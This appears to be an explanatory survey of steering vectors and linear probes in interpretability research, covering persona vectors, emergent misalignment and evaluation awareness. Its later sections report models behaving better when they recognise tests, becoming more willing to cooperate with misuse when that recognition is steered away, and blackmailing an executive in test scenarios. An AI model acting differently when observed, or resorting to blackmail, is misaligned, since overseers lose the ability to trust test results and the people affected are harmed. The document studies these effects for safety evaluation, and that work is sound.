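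The remedy is to test v on text messages, which doesn't require knowing the model's own direction. Researchers can sometimes predict where steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied each model's output matrix to activations from intermediate layers and counted how often the right next token ranked first. Across 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, the best score over all layers correlated strongly with how much a mean-difference vector could raise the probability of a chosen answer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models). The method covers only single-token answers, so it may not work for a trait like formality, which is spread over a whole reply.

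### Reading along a vector

Null components can make a detector inaccurate without affecting steering. Even without them, the best vector for detection may differ from the best one for steering.

Suppose formal texts average 2 higher than casual texts on each of two independent, normally distributed coordinates. Within each kind of text, the standard deviation is 1 on the first coordinate and 3 on the second. The mean difference, (2, 2), weights both coordinates equally although the second is much noisier. The Fisher discriminant, a standard tool for telling two groups apart, divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (2, 0.22). For a random pair of one formal and one casual text, the formal text scores higher 81% of the time along the mean difference and 93% of the time along the discriminant.

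If a formality score rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate, a step of length one along the mean difference raises the score by 1.41, while a step of the same length along the discriminant raises it by 1.10. The discriminant is therefore the worse steering vector, even though it is the better detector.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions running from a version of the discriminant to the mean difference in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They chose strengths at which each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

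Detectors also seemed to transfer better between models than mean-difference vectors did. When carried over by a linear map fitted on neutral text, detectors kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Mean-difference vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

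*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found, across 50 behaviors, that the separation between positive and negative examples explained almost none of the variation in steering success (R² = 0.002). In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a direction inside Gemma 3 12B predicted whether the model would blackmail an executive in a test scenario. Standard steering along that direction did not control the choice, but steering along a nearby direction for "desperate versus calm" did.

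If a detector passes a test on labeled examples, the existence of other good detectors doesn't make it less reliable, at least on texts like those in the test.

### Calling the vector a representation

The representation claim is about one specific vector, so tests that both v and v + v₀ pass can't support it. Such tests may still justify a weaker claim, for instance that the model uses some direction within a particular subspace.

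A vector can also be labeled with the wrong concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that a vector built for one ethical framework can replace one built for a rival framework. Both vectors may act through something the frameworks share, so successful steering with a "utilitarian" vector is poor evidence that the model represents utilitarianism in particular.

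### Are prediction and control enough?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a system, even if it is not the only one. They point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. They also think that stating the goal of an explanation resolves the dispute over DAS. Makelov and colleagues wanted to know the mechanism, while Wu and colleagues could defend DAS as a means of prediction and control.

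Much useful work doesn't depend on knowing what a steering vector represents. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, compared with 2 to 5 points when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. A developer could use this method without deciding whether the vector represents ignorance, but would have to check how many correct answers it loses.

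The usual reply is that safety conclusions often depend on detection or representation. Monitoring a deployed model for deception requires a detector that works on unlabeled data. Developers also use internal evidence to judge how far to trust their behavioral tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analyses of model internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment".

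As a pragmatist can point out, these claims are also predictions about how the model will behave in deployment. But the developer wants the predictions before deployment, when they can't be checked directly, and usually trusts them because of a belief about what the vector represents. An ambiguity can then change the conclusion even if it made no difference on the tested prompts.

### Interpretations as statistical estimates

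*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view but argues for stricter standards of evidence. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

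The paper proposes that researchers treat an interpretation as an estimate from limited data. They would first specify the questions it has to answer and how much weight each gets (μ), the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error (D). For a steering vector, the questions might ask how formal the reply to a new prompt will be after an edit. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error:

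L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(true answer to q, answer given by e)

The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the method returned.

It also recommends null models that should lack the mechanism under study, such as the randomized copies of BERT described earlier. The smallest possible p-value with B null runs is 1/(B + 1), so 20 runs can be enough to get below 0.05.

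The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can go wrong. The table applies them to the formality vector.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A different 50 sentence pairs would give a different v | Resample the pairs and report the spread |
| Misspecification | No single direction predicts the replies well | Report the remaining error |
| Non-identifiability | Several directions predict them equally well | Ask more questions or allow fewer explanations |
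| Mismatch between measurement and claim | v is a mean difference, but the claim is about what the model uses | Compare with null models |

Error bars reflect only estimation error. The mean difference between formal and casual activations, v, is identifiable, so with enough sentence pairs a researcher can measure it as precisely as they like and still not know whether the model uses it. Null models help more, but a vector can outperform every random network because of something other than formality.

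Some researchers object that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the better methods, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Others object that a network really does implement one particular algorithm. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that finding that algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

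A harder objection is that researchers can choose the questions and the allowed explanations so that their preferred explanation comes out best. The proposal can't prevent this and only requires them to disclose the choice. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

Reporting every equivalent steering vector is difficult, because a score on 100 prompts can leave thousands of dimensions undetermined. It would be more practical to sample some of the equivalent vectors and report which conclusions hold for all the sampled vectors.

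### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to steer and monitor a model's character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reuses their procedure for 240 traits. A language model writes pairs of system prompts (instructions given before a conversation), one encouraging a trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The vector is the mean difference in activations between the two sets of answers.

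There is good evidence that steering works. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that adding such a vector makes models misbehave and subtracting it suppresses the misbehavior. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in OLMo-3-7B's training still steer the finished model, and concludes from this that the same direction persists through all later stages.

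Steering alone can't establish that vectors from early and late in pretraining point in the same direction. Comparing the vectors directly is more informative, and the paper's comparison shows that they keep changing during pretraining before they stabilize. The early and late vectors may share only a component that produces most of the steering effect.

For monitoring, *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether readings along persona vectors track the strength of a trait. A language model wrote system prompts that called for each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level, and the readings changed roughly linearly with the level. But the procedure also builds the vectors from contrasting system prompts. The result shows that the vectors can measure how strongly a prompt calls for a trait, which is easier than detecting a trait that no prompt called for.

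Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as deleting files, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that such training produces. This is better evidence for the detection claim because no prompt asks for the trait in this case.

*Where is the Mind?* calls persona vectors "the mechanistic basis of emergent misalignment", citing evidence that the vectors steer behavior and predict shifts. One vector can do both through unrelated components, so the claim needs more support, such as evidence that the same part of the vector moves during fine-tuning and changes behavior.

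A missing vector is also hard to interpret. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard procedure finds no direction, although researchers can recover one by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model. Someone using only the standard procedure might wrongly conclude that the model had no such trait to monitor.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

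Developers worry that a model might behave well in safety tests only because it recognizes them as tests. To investigate, they can steer against this recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that such steering raised the rate of misaligned responses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 8%, and calls the higher figure more realistic. The higher figure is more realistic only if the steered model behaves as it would in deployment.

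According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some of the vectors came from contrasting sentences that introduced a fictional scenario with sentences that introduced a real one. A model that stops treating a scenario as fiction might change its behavior for reasons unrelated to tests.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. Inhibiting the model's "evaluation awareness representations" modestly increased some misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic concluded that the deployed model may be somewhat more willing to take part in misuse than the tests suggest.

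It also gave a rival explanation, that the model recognizes misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. The model would then do the same check in deployment, so the unsteered results would better predict its behavior there. Both explanations predict the observed rise. Mowshowitz comments that it should not be so hard to test which is right.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute tried the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated summary of the team's post, describes two kinds of control. The team tested the steered model on mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering had not simply broken it. They also tried vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as one about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf.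 If the evaluation vectors alone had changed the blackmail rate, the team could have ruled out a general effect of steering with vectors of this kind.

The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as an evaluation vector did. The model typically blackmailed when steered toward "bottom shelf", but when steered toward "top shelf" it never did and often remarked that it was being evaluated.

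This is strong evidence against inferring what a vector does from the sentences used to build it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that awareness of testing prevents blackmail, because the shelf vector changed both together. That vector may happen to contain a component that affects evaluation awareness. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real difference between tested and untested behavior.

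Splitting a vector into parts can expose an ambiguity that such controls miss. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B, built from prompts that say either a machine or a human will grade the answers. The post presents the vector's effects as evidence that the model has different personas for different contexts. A reader of the post split the vector into one part for the evaluator and another for the grading criterion, and measured several traits, including power-seeking.

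| Steering | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Whole vector | 33 |
| Evaluator part | 42 |
| Criterion part | 13 |
| Random vector | 24 |

The criterion part lowered the score by 6, and the evaluator part raised it by 23. The drop may be noise, since the reader called the work rushed and a random vector raised the score by 5. The rise is less likely to be noise, and it suggests that the effect depends on which aspect of "automated grading" a vector captures.

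Researchers can also test steering on a model whose deployment behavior they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made it act as if deployed while researchers were evaluating it, and they could check this directly, whatever the vector represents. Applying the method to Claude requires the further assumption that Claude's awareness of tests, which nobody trained in on purpose, works in a similar way.

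Researchers also try to detect evaluation awareness without steering. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, and infers that the model represents the distinction. The probes might instead rely on some other systematic difference between the two sets, such as length or formatting.

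A detector's missed cases matter as much as its false alarms. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that awareness was detected from the model's internals in about 29% of test scenarios, and suggests that behavior in the other 71% is a more reliable signal. If the detector caught only half of the aware cases and raised no false alarms, 58% of all scenarios would involve awareness, including about 41% of those in which none was detected.

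Agreement between different methods can reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a pair of models, one trained to describe activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which the researchers corroborated with independent methods. Such agreement is better evidence than another steering vector built from similar sentences, because that vector could share the same confound.
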